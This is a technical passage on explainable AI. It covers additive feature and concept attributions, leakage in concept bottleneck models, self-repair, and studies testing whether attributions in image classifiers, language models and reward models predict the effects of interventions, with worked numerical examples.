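Requiring an association with the outcome can also exclude features that matter. Suppose two fair coins determine the outcome by exclusive-or, so that it is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. Knowing how one coin landed leaves the probability of a 1 at one half. Each coin's covariance with the outcome is therefore zero, as is every other measure of association between a single coin and the outcome, even though the two coins together determine it completely.

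Under Wilming and colleagues' definition, neither coin is important, so a method that credits both produces two false positives. That is hard to accept, since the coins are the only causes of the outcome. Changing either coin also changes the outcome, which is not true of the cellar or the breakfast.

As in the earlier model with this rule, a Shapley value gives each coin +1/4 when the outcome is 1, because it includes each coin's contribution when the other is known. The cc-Shapley values are the same, since neither coin is a collider. Martin and Haufe guarantee a value of zero only for features with no open path to the outcome in the causal graph, and each coin has an arrow to the outcome. PatternLocal can also credit features that matter only in combination, as in its example with two signals, because the output rises or falls with each of them near a given input. An additive model needs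 a term for the pair, and Clark and colleagues extend their method to such terms. An analyst who dropped every feature with no association of its own with the outcome would delete both coins, leaving a model that predicts no better than chance.

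## Splitting an output into concept contributions

A feature explanation of an image assigns each pixel a contribution to the output, and the reader has to work out what the important pixels have in common. A concept explanation instead divides the output among properties such as stripes or grass, which the method first locates in the network's hidden layers.

### The sum for a linear final layer

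An image classifier usually turns a picture into a long list of numbers, the hidden vector $z$, and computes a logit for each class from that list. If this last step is linear, the logit for zebra is $b + w \cdot z$. Here $b$ is the bias of the class, $w$ is its list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose each concept $i$ corresponds to a direction $u_i$ in the space of hidden vectors. For one picture,

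$$z = \sum_i a_i u_i + r$$

where $a_i$ is the concept activation and $r$ is whatever the concepts leave over. Putting this into the logit gives

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_i a_i\,(u_i \cdot w) + r \cdot w$$

Each concept contributes its activation times a concept weight, $u_i \cdot w$. This weight is the same for every picture. The last term is the residual. The equation holds for any choice of directions and activations because $r$ always makes up the difference.

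Suppose the zebra class has a bias of −1, a weight of 1.5 for stripes and a weight of −0.5 for grass. A picture has a stripes activation of 2, a grass activation of 4 and a residual of 0.7:

$$0.7 = -1 + 2 \times 1.5 + 4 \times (-0.5) + 0.7 = -1 + 3 - 2 + 0.7$$

As with features, the signs depend on the point of comparison. If the average activations are 0.5 for stripes and 5 for grass, centring on them changes the constant to −1 + 0.75 − 2.5 = −2.75. Stripes now contribute (2 − 0.5) × 1.5 = 2.25, and grass contributes (4 − 5) × (−0.5) = 0.5:

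$$0.7 = -2.75 + 2.25 + 0.5 + 0.7$$

Grass's contribution changes from −2 to +0.5 because the picture has less grass than average. The model still subtracts 0.5 for each unit of grass. The constant of −2.75 is the average logit only if the residual averages zero. If the residual averages 0.2, centring it too gives a constant of −2.55 and a residual of 0.5.

Both sums describe only the final layer. They show how the model uses a stripes activation of 2, but not which parts of the picture produced it.

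### Where the concepts come from

One way to get concepts is to train the model on them. To build a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, annotators mark whether each training picture contains concepts such as stripes or grass. The network learns to predict these labels, and the final layer predicts the class from the predicted concepts alone. If the final layer is linear, the sum of the concept contributions has no residual. But someone has to label the concepts in advance, and the final layer can't use any information that the predicted concepts don't carry.

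The zero point of a concept's activation depends on the design. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that pass on each concept's probability and others that pass on its logit. With probabilities, a concept contributes nothing if it is certainly absent, but with logits it contributes nothing when its probability is 50%. At a probability of 10%, the logit is −2.2, so a concept with weight +1.5 contributes −3.3.

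A user can look for concept directions in a trained network. For stripes, the user collects pictures with and without them and trains a linear classifier to separate the pictures' hidden vectors. The classifier's weights give a direction that measures how strongly stripes are present. The sum needs a different direction for $u_i$, and Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) explain why in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. A decoding direction is used to detect the concept in the hidden vector, while an encoding direction is the direction in which the network adds the concept to that vector.

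Suppose hidden vectors have two entries, and the network represents stripes along (1, 0) and bright lighting along (1, 1). A picture with 2 units of stripes and 3 of lighting has the hidden vector (5, 3). To measure stripes independently of lighting, a classifier has to subtract the second entry from the first, so its decoding direction is (1, −1), which gives 5 − 3 = 2. If the weights for the zebra logit are (1.5, 2), each unit of stripes raises the logit by 1.5, so the 2 units contribute 2 × 1.5 = +3. Using the decoding direction as $u_i$ would give a weight of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and a contribution of −1.

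The second entry of the hidden vector acts as a suppressor variable here, and the activation pattern from the previous section corrects for it. Dividing that pattern, calculated for the hidden entries, by the variance of the concept activation gives an estimate of the encoding direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues then read the concept activation with the decoding direction and multiply it by the class's weight for the encoding direction. They do this for every patch of the picture to map each concept's contribution.

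Some methods need no concept labels. ICE, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, collects hidden vectors from many pictures of one class and approximates each vector as a sum of a few shared directions, each multiplied by a non-negative amount. These directions are called a dictionary. Other methods build the dictionary with principal component analysis, clustering or a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden vector as a list of activations, most of them zero. An analyst then names each direction, for example "stripes", after looking at the pictures that activate it most. The name is the analyst's interpretation, and a wrong name would not change the sum.

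*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a concept span several directions. The method groups hidden vectors that are combinations of one another and uses the main directions of each group as the concept. The residual is whatever is orthogonal to all the concepts. The concepts needn't be orthogonal to one another, because network training doesn't enforce this.

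As a result, a concept's contribution can depend on which other concepts are on the list. For example, a hidden vector of (3, 2) with class weights of (1.5, −0.5) and a bias of zero gives a logit of 3.5. If stripes, along (1, 0), are the only concept, they contribute 4.5 and the residual is −1. If the analyst adds a concept "animal" along (1, 1), the hidden vector splits into one unit of stripes and two units of animal. Stripes then contribute 1.5 and animal contributes 2, with no residual. The contribution of stripes falls by two thirds, although the picture, the model and the stripes direction are unchanged.

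### TCAV measures a frequency

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, also uses a concept direction but doesn't produce an additive explanation. For each picture of a class, TCAV calculates whether the class score rises when the hidden vector moves slightly in the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it rises. A score of 0.8 for stripes and zebra means that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for 80% of zebra pictures.

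This share doesn't measure how much the score rises or how strongly the picture shows stripes. It has no constant term, and the TCAV scores of several concepts don't add up to an output. A concept can have a TCAV score of 1 and still contribute nothing to the output for a particular picture if its activation there is zero.

The difference is clearest at a linear final layer, where a step along a concept direction changes the logit by the same amount for every picture. The TCAV score can therefore only be 0 or 1, unless the direction has no effect. Stripes, with a weight of 1.5, and a concept with a weight of 0.01 both get a score of 1, while grass gets 0. TCAV is more informative at earlier layers, where the same step can raise the logit for some pictures and lower it for others.

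The choice between decoding and encoding directions also affects TCAV scores. In the lighting example, a step along the decoding direction (1, −1) lowers the zebra logit for every picture, so stripes would get a TCAV score of 0 even though adding stripes raises the logit. Doumanoglou and colleagues follow earlier researchers in taking such steps along the encoding direction instead.

### The sign of a concept weight is relative to other classes

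When a model chooses among many classes, a positive concept weight for a class does not necessarily favour that class over the others. The softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the concept "four legs" has a weight of +1 for zebra and +3 for horse. One more unit of the concept raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 3. The log-odds of zebra against horse therefore fall by 2, which reduces the odds to about 14% of their previous value.

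Whether the probability of zebra rises or falls depends on the other logits. Add a third class, antelope, with a weight of 0 for this concept. If the three classes start out equally likely, one more unit lowers the probability of zebra from 33% to 11%, because horse gains far more. If the model has already almost ruled out horse, with a logit 6 below the other two, the same unit raises the probability of zebra from 50% to 72%. For a small increase in the activation $a$, the rule is

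$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial a} = p_k\Big(v_k - \sum_j p_j v_j\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $v_k$ is its weight for the concept. A class gains if its weight exceeds the average weight, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability.

Adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Weights of +1, +3 and 0 therefore give the same predictions as −2, 0 and −3, so the plus sign for zebra has no meaning on its own. A two-class model with a single logit doesn't have this problem, because its logit is already a comparison between the two classes.

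With more classes, an analyst can restore the comparison by subtracting one class's sum from another's. Suppose grass has a weight of −0.5 for zebra, as before, and −1.5 for horse. A grass activation of 4 contributes −2 to the zebra logit and −6 to the horse logit, so it contributes 4 × (−0.5 + 1.5) = +4 to the log-odds of zebra against horse. The +4 is the relevant contribution for explaining why the model answered "zebra" rather than "horse".

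An analyst can also subtract the average weight over all classes. That gives every weight a definite sign, but the sign then depends on which classes are included, so adding ten breeds of horse could change it.

### Fidelity error and additivity error

If an explanation leaves out the residual, its contributions may not add up to the model's output. Kůr and colleagues trace this difference to two sources, using a framework that covers most methods with a concept dictionary. They treat each method as two functions, an encoder that turns the hidden vector into concept activations and a decoder that turns those activations back into an approximate hidden vector. The model's remaining layers can then compute an output from the approximation.

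This gives three outputs for each picture: the model's own output $f$, the output $f_A$ that the model computes from the reconstructed hidden vector, and the sum $f_\varphi$ of the constant and the concept contributions. The constant is the output when every activation is zero. Kůr and colleagues measure each gap as a root mean square over many inputs:

- Fidelity error is the gap between $f$ and $f_A$. It arises because the concepts don't capture everything in the hidden vector.
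- Additivity error is the gap between $f_A$ and $f_\varphi$. It arises because a constant plus one term per concept can't exactly describe a curved function.
- Attribution error is the gap between $f$ and $f_\varphi$, which is the gap a reader of the explanation cares about.

By the triangle inequality,

$$\text{attribution error} \le \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}$$

Additivity error is zero when the decoder and the remaining layers together form an affine function (a constant plus a weighted sum). A linear decoder followed by a linear final layer meets this condition, however complicated the encoder is. In the zebra example, the concepts alone give −1 + 3 − 2 = 0, while the model's logit is 0.7. The whole gap is fidelity error.

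Explaining a probability instead of a logit generally breaks the condition. Suppose the model only has to tell zebras from everything else, so that a logit of 0.7 means a probability of 66.8%. The reconstructed logit of 0 gives 50%, and with both activations at zero the probability is 26.9%. Kůr and colleagues consider three common rules for the contributions. Insertion switches on one concept alone, occlusion switches off one concept and leaves the rest on, and gradient-times-input multiplies the slope by the activation. All three give +3 and −2 for the logit, but they disagree about the probability (in percentage points):

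| Rule | Constant | Stripes | Grass | Sum | Additivity error | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 26.9 | +61.2 | −22.2 | 65.9 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Occlusion | 26.9 | +45.3 | −38.1 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 32.7 |
| Gradient-times-input | 26.9 | +75.0 | −50.0 | 51.9 | 1.9 | 14.9 |

Fidelity error is 16.8 points in every row. The insertion sum is within a point of the model's output only because its two errors happen to cancel. With occlusion, the errors add up, and the attribution error equals the upper bound set by the inequality. A sum close to the model's output is therefore weak evidence that the concepts capture what the model uses, at least for a single picture.

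Kůr and colleagues also show that the fidelity error is at most the error in reconstructing the hidden vector times the largest factor by which the remaining layers can amplify a change. For a single logit after a linear final layer, that factor is the length of the class's weight vector. A reconstruction error of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 3, for example, give a fidelity error of at most 1.5. They tested the bounds on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with five ways of building a dictionary and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the final layer's output.

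With the four affine decoders, additivity error was zero apart from rounding. With the non-linear decoder, the theoretical bound on the attribution error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so the bound has little practical value. A user of such a decoder can instead compare the sum with the model's output on a sample of inputs. This comparison also helps in choosing a rule. In these tests, gradient-times-input had an additivity error of at most 0.25, while insertion and occlusion had errors between 0.8 and 4.5 that grew with the number of concepts.

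These results concern only whether the numbers add up. Random, mutually perpendicular directions reconstruct every hidden vector perfectly if there are as many of them as the vector has entries. With a linear final layer, both errors are then zero, even though nobody could name any of the "concepts". Kůr and colleagues therefore state that the meaning of the concepts requires a separate evaluation.

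### What a large bias or residual can hide

The bias can absorb the contribution of any concept whose activation is the same in every picture. Suppose every picture in the data shows an outdoor scene, with an "outdoors" activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, which adds 2 to every zebra logit. An explanation that doesn't list "outdoors" can raise the constant by 2 and still match every output in the data. A reader would see a large constant but no sign that the model relies on outdoor scenes until someone tested the model on a photograph of a zebra indoors.

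The constant may also include an offset from the dictionary. Sparse autoencoder decoders usually add a fixed vector to every reconstruction, so when all concepts are off, the output is the model's bias plus the effect of that vector. The constant can then correctly differ from the bias in the model's final layer, but the explanation should state what the constant includes.

A residual is a net amount, so it can hide large influences that cancel. The 0.7 in the zebra example might be the sum of +5.2 for a photographer's watermark and −4.5 for a fence. A residual can also determine the classification when the decision is close. If the model only has to tell zebras from everything else, the listed concepts alone give "zebra" a probability of exactly 50%, and the residual is what makes the model classify the picture as a zebra.

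Vielhaben and colleagues give the real example of a picture that a version of ResNet-50 classified as a police van. They interpret the concepts as windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. All five contributed positively, and only the residual, which mainly covered the background, contributed negatively. The explanation shows that something outside the five concepts counted against "police van", but doesn't identify it.

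For this example they chose enough concepts to reach a completeness score of 0.5. Their score is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of the class's weight vector at right angles to all the concepts. A score of 0.5 means that half of the squared length of the weight vector lies outside the concepts. It doesn't mean that the concepts account for half of the logit in every picture. The residual also depends on the picture's hidden vector, so it can be close to zero in one picture and larger than all the listed contributions in another. A user who wants to trust the concepts for a whole class should therefore look at the residual over many pictures.

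A small residual can also come from an explanation that is too flexible. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to approximate a classifier's pre-softmax score as a bias plus a weighted sum of concept values, with weights that can change for each picture. They regard the remaining gap as information that the concepts can't explain, but warn that the second network may take a shortcut by using very few concepts. For the zebra picture, a stripes weight of 0.85 and a grass weight of 0 would give −1 + 2 × 0.85 = 0.7, an exact match that ignores grass and whatever was in the residual. To discourage such shortcuts, they pushed the weights towards rough estimates of the classifier's own sensitivities early in training.

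### A language model with a concept module

The company Guide Labs has applied the same sum to text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A language model computes a logit for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could fill a given position. In Steerling-8B, a concept module just before the final layer splits the hidden vector $h$ into three parts:

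$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The known part $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts. An automatic pipeline drew up a list of more than 33,000 such concepts and labelled the passages of the training text with them. The unknown part $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of directions for concepts that the model learned without labels, three times as many as the known ones. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the final layer is linear, the logit of token $y$ splits in the same way, with $W_y$ as the token's weights:

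$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The known and unknown terms each split into one contribution per concept. After mid-training, a second training stage, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time, so an output has at most 160 concept contributions and a residual. The formula has no bias term, so even the effect of a token's general frequency has to come from a concept or the residual.

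The split is exact, but this alone is no achievement, because $\varepsilon$ makes up the difference by definition and would do so in any model. The achievement would be a small residual. Madsen and colleagues trained the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, and randomly switched off the residual during training so that the model would rely on it less. They then measured the share

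$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

averaged over predictions on text that they had kept out of training. Known and unknown concepts together accounted for 85.1% after the first training stage and 87.6% after mid-training. The residual accounted for the other 14.9% and 12.4%.

The measure combines known and unknown concepts, so much of the 87.6% could come from concepts without names, which a reader couldn't put into words. The measure also adds absolute values. If the known concepts contribute +6, the unknown ones −5 and the residual +1, the concepts get a share of 92%, although the residual supplies half of the net logit of 2. And as with zebras and horses, only differences between logits affect the prediction, so a concept that adds 2 to the logit of every token increases the share without changing any prediction.

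To check the names of the known concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits each concept raises most and had a language model rate how well those tokens fit the concept's name. After mid-training, the average rating was 3.77 out of 5, so the names fit fairly well on average, but individual names may not.

Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual, which raises the share to 100% by construction. They kept the residual because the model performed too poorly without it. The hidden vector evidently contained useful information that the concept module, as trained, did not reproduce.

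## Testing concept contributions by intervention

The contributions in a concept explanation can add up exactly and still fail to predict what the model does when a concept changes. To test whether they predict this, a researcher has to change the concept and run the model again. The researcher can make the change in three places, and the effect measured is different for each.

### Three places to change a concept

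In a concept bottleneck model, a user can intervene by overwriting a concept's score. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this intervention as replacing the score with the number that corresponds to a chosen value, such as "present". The image and the other scores stay the same, so the resulting change in the output is the direct effect of that score. If the final layer is linear, the change in the output always equals the weight times the change in the score. In the zebra example of the previous section, lowering the stripes activation from 2 to 0 lowers the logit by 3, which is the contribution of stripes. This test can't fail, because it only repeats the arithmetic. Replacing predicted scores with the true values and checking whether accuracy improves is a more informative test.

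In other networks, a researcher can remove a direction from the hidden vector (ablation) or add some of it (steering). The change then passes through every later layer, so the resulting change in the output is a total effect. A concept weight measures only the concept's direct effect on the output. The two agree if the intervention comes just before a linear final layer, but they can differ widely at earlier layers.

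The researcher can also change the concept in the input itself, for instance by rewriting a text. This measures the total effect of the concept on the model's output, including anything else in the text that changes with it. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use a simulated hiring example in which an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, and these influence the applicant's quality. Replacing "she" with "he" in a personal statement leaves education and experience alone. To include the indirect effect, one has to rewrite the statement with the education and experience that the same applicant would have had. The individual causal concept effect is then

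$$\text{ICaCE} = f(\tilde x) - f(x)$$

where $x$ is the original text and $\tilde x$ is the text that the same process would have produced with the concept changed and all chance factors held fixed.

| What the researcher changes | Which effect | On what |
|---|---|---|
| A concept score in a bottleneck model | direct, with the other scores held fixed | the class output |
| A direction in a hidden layer | total, through all later layers | the model's output |
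| The concept in the input | total, including the concept's consequences if they change too | the model's output |

As with features, none of these is an effect on the real outcome.

### Leakage

A concept score leaks if it carries more information than the probability that the concept is present, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines it. Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell zebras from okapis, which both have stripes, and "stripes" is its only concept. During training, the network can learn to give zebras a stripes score of 0.9 and okapis one of 0.6. With the final layer

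$$\text{zebra logit} = -15 + 20 \cdot \text{stripes}$$

zebras get +3 and okapis get −3, so every prediction is correct. If a user corrects the stripes score to 1 for both animals, both get +5 and the model calls every okapi a zebra. With equal numbers of each animal, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the user entered only true information. The weight of 20 doesn't describe how strongly stripes favour "zebra", because the model was using the score to pass on which animal it saw.

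*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concept labels. In the example, this is 50 percentage points. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines an intervention score as the accuracy of a final layer trained on the true labels, minus the model's accuracy after a user has corrected every concept. Both accuracies are 50% in the example, so the score is zero despite the leakage. This fits the paper's warning that good performance after corrections doesn't rule out leakage, although poor performance always indicates it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) checks for leakage by predicting the class from only the concepts least related to it. If the predicted concept scores give higher accuracy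 than the true concept labels, they must contain extra information.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports how the accuracy of trained models changes as a user corrects randomly chosen groups of concepts one after another. In models with continuous scores, trained together with the final layer, accuracy dipped sharply midway through the corrections, which the paper attributes to leakage. Accuracy rose steadily in models trained with a penalty on excess information in the scores. Models restricted to yes-or-no scores started with much lower accuracy and needed many corrections to reach a high level.

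### Correlated concepts

If the examples used to find a concept direction also differ in another property, the direction includes that difference, and steering along the direction changes both the concept and the other property.

A reward model scores a language model's answers with a single number, which determines what the language model learns to produce. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) extracted directions for six concepts, added each to the hidden vector of the reward model Skywork, and measured the change in reward. One unit of "confidence" raised the reward by 0.77, and one unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Hedging is nearly the opposite of confidence, so we would expect opposite signs if each direction captured only its own concept. The two directions probably share a component that the model rewards, such as the general quality of an answer, in which case neither slope measures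 the effect of the named concept.

### Confounding between concept and label

A concept can also correlate with the label in the training data. Waterbirds is a dataset of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background, water or land, matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Suppose that a model's waterbird logit is 2 higher for a waterbird than for a landbird and 1 higher for water than for land in the background. If both kinds of bird are equally common, the average logit for pictures with water exceeds that for pictures without it by

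$$1 + 2 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 2.8$$

Replacing the background alone would change the logit by only 1. Estimating the effect of water by comparing existing pictures therefore gives almost three times its true effect on the model.

The effect of 1 is real, but it is a weakness of the model. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for such concepts without background labels. They split a trained classifier's hidden vectors into ten concepts per class. For each misclassified picture, they adjust the hidden vector slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then check which concepts have switched on or off. The adjustment tends to add the water concept when the model has missed a waterbird, and to remove it when the model has mistaken a landbird for a waterbird. Concepts that describe the bird itself change less.

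Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and up to 10.4 points on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the confounder. Groups are defined by combining the label with the confounded attribute. The suppressed concepts don't always match the suspected confounder. Among statistically significant pairs, their correlation with the background on Waterbirds averaged 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts, but their correlation with gender on CelebA was only 0.16, compared with 0.12. The CelebA intervention therefore shows that the model relied on something it could do without, but only weakly supports calling it "gender".

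### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component can change the output by much less than the component contributes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between words. The head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components make up for the other 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair.

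*The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how compensation by later layers depends on the depth of the ablated layer. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. Ablating very late layers had almost only direct effects, since few layers remained to compensate. Compensation was most regular at intermediate depths. At layer 23 of 32, it explained 92% of the variance in how much the direct effects of later layers changed.

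Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components are active all along, rather than switching on after a failure, and normally work against the component that the researcher removes. In the example, a later component might contribute −0.3 in response to the head's signal. Ablating the head removes both its +0.5 and the −0.3, so the logit falls by 0.2. An additive explanation that lists +0.5 and −0.3 correctly describes the direct contributions, but a reader would be wrong to expect the logit to fall by 0.5 without the head.

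They tested the idea on four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the two verdicts, between 52.7% and 56.6%. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal of these core neurons step by step, and measured the contribution $E$ of other directions to the correct verdict at each step. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the core signal, with 1 for the unmodified model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the partner statement, the contributions approximately follow

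$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the direction opposes the core. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In the Gemma model, one such direction's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the core signal weakened and reversed.

A backup that switches on at some threshold would produce a bend. But lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This supports a gradual response, at least between −1 and 1, although another smooth curve might fit as well. All four models did the same task, and the researchers chose directions associated with words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing directions may differ on other tasks or among other directions.

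### SHAP values for sparse-autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether the size and sign of contributions predict the effects of interventions. They used the language model GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder that rewrites its layer-7 hidden vector as 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One was a logistic regression, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features.

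The researchers explained the probes with SHAP, with Integrated Gradients, and by multiplying each feature's slope by the distance of its value from the feature's average. They then steered each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word.

For the neural network, the three attribution methods ranked the features similarly. Integrated Gradients and the slope method had a rank correlation of 0.80, SHAP and Integrated Gradients 0.62, and SHAP and the slope method 0.42. The correlations with the measured effects were much lower. In the table, "size" compares magnitudes only, "direction" takes the sign into account, and an asterisk marks a result that survived correction for multiple tests:

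| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | all three attribution methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | slope times distance | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | size of the feature's weights | −0.01 | none |

Xie and Al-Moubayed count four of eight tests as surviving for the logistic regression and two of seven for the neural network. The three attribution methods are mathematically identical for a logistic regression, so its four successes are only two distinct results out of four. The table covers only steering at the last word. When they steered at every word, the same results survived for the logistic regression and none did for the neural network. In ten smaller tests with 20 random features each,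 no result survived correction across all the draws.

The failure on direction has a simple cause in the logistic regression. A feature's score was its average contribution over 2,000 reviews, which is

$$\text{weight} \times (\text{average over the 2,000 reviews} - \text{average over the background})$$

The background was 100 other reviews from the same corpus, so the difference in parentheses is only sampling error. If a feature with a weight of 0.5 averages 0.20 in the 2,000 reviews and 0.22 in the background, its score is −0.01. With a background average of 0.18, the score would be +0.01. Steering always increases the feature, so the direction of its effect should depend on the slope, which the weight captures but the average of centred contributions loses.

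Contributions for single sentences don't cancel in this way. When Xie and Al-Moubayed considered only features active in a given sentence, these contributions predicted direction better than the averages did, with mean correlations of 0.14 against −0.31 for the logistic regression and 0.09 against −0.44 for the neural network. They were still poor predictors, and they predicted size no better than the averages.

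In a further experiment, the researchers edited the reviews and checked whether SHAP ranked features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked the changed feature above the random one in 79% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so in 52% of pairs, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Features that matter because something is missing seem hard to find with these methods.

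The main limitation is that the attributions explain the probes, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. A probe can use a feature that records sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP is exact for the logistic regression probe, so its poor match with the interventions isn't evidence that it misdescribes that probe. The study shows that people shouldn't treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the underlying language model, even when attribution methods agree. The methods share most of their formula, so they would agree regardless of what GPT-2 did.

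### Attribution and patching in reward models

Nadaf avoids this mismatch by explaining and measuring the same output. A reward model's final layer is linear, so the reward is a constant plus one contribution from the word embedding and one from each component. Each of the two models he studied has 64 components, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each of 32 layers. The sum has the same form as an additive concept attribution, although the components are parts of the network.

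For the intervention, he took a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and replaced one component's activations for the preferred answer with those for the rejected one. Researchers call this patching. He repeated it for every component and calculated the rank correlation between the size of the contributions and the size of the resulting changes in reward:

| Type of preference | Skywork | ArmoRM |
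|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

If contributions predicted the effects of patching, these values would be close to 1, but none of the six is strongly positive. Each value comes from a single preference pair, so it may differ for another pair. The 64 components in each test are also parts of the same network and are not independent cases.

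In the helpfulness example for Skywork, the largest contributions came from the MLPs of the last three layers (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 reward units), but the largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs and the first attention part (30.3, 11.5 and 6.1 units). Patching an early component measures its total effect, while its contribution is only the direct part.

According to Nadaf, patching late MLPs has a near-zero effect because they are redundant, so parallel paths can compensate for them. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the final layer come after it. A likelier reason is that it contributes about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its activations changes little. Its contribution of 5.6 is relative to having no last MLP, whereas the patch compares one answer with another. An accurate contribution can therefore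 fail the test if the intervention uses a different point of comparison.

### Where attributions predict interventions

The same study found a positive result for its six concept directions. For each direction, Nadaf calculated the slope of the reward under steering and the alignment with the final layer's weights, which measures the concept weight. On Skywork, the slopes and alignments ranked the directions in the same order. However, each slope was 2.8 to 3.0 times the alignment, which is what arithmetic alone would produce if the steering took place near the end of the network. On ArmoRM, all six signs matched, but the rankings agreed only partly and the effects were about a hundred times smaller.

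Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, provide a stronger test because they intervene throughout the network. They sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from the language model Qwen3-8B. For each answer, they calculated attributions for many internal features by multiplying each feature's activation by the slope of the answer's logits. They then grouped answers with similar meanings and attributions, chose a typical answer from each group, and steered its five or ten features with the largest attributions. If the attributions are right, strengthening features with positive attributions and weakening those with negative ones should make the whole group more likely.

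Steering strength correlated modestly with the change in the group's logits, at between 0.20 and 0.39 across nine settings. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05 when Cho and colleagues grouped answers by meaning alone, and between 0.10 and 0.23 when they used the attributions of a randomly chosen answer from the group. Full steering against the attributions lowered the logit score by 0.9 to 2.2 on average, while full steering in their favour raised it by only 0.3 to 0.6.

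Even at the highest correlation, 0.39, steering strength accounts for about 15% of the variation in its effect. These values can't be compared directly with those of Xie and Al-Moubayed, because they relate the strength of an intervention to its effect, not one feature's attribution to another's. They do show that attributions can be used to identify a set of features that moves the output in the predicted direction, when the explanation and the intervention concern the same output.

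The experiments by Ahmad and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used only the model's weights to measure how closely the direction a core neuron writes to matches the direction a later component reads from. The rank correlation between this match and the size of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match does not indicate the sign of $\gamma$, so they still had to intervene to find out whether a component opposed the core.

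### Benchmarks of concept effects on text

To compare explanation methods fairly, researchers need texts for which they know the effect of changing a concept. Abraham and colleagues published the first such benchmark, CEBaB, in 2022. It consists of short restaurant reviews with four concepts. Human writers edited each review to change one concept, and the researchers treated the difference between a model's outputs for the two versions as the true effect. Many popular explanation methods did no better than a simple comparison with another review that had the desired concept values.

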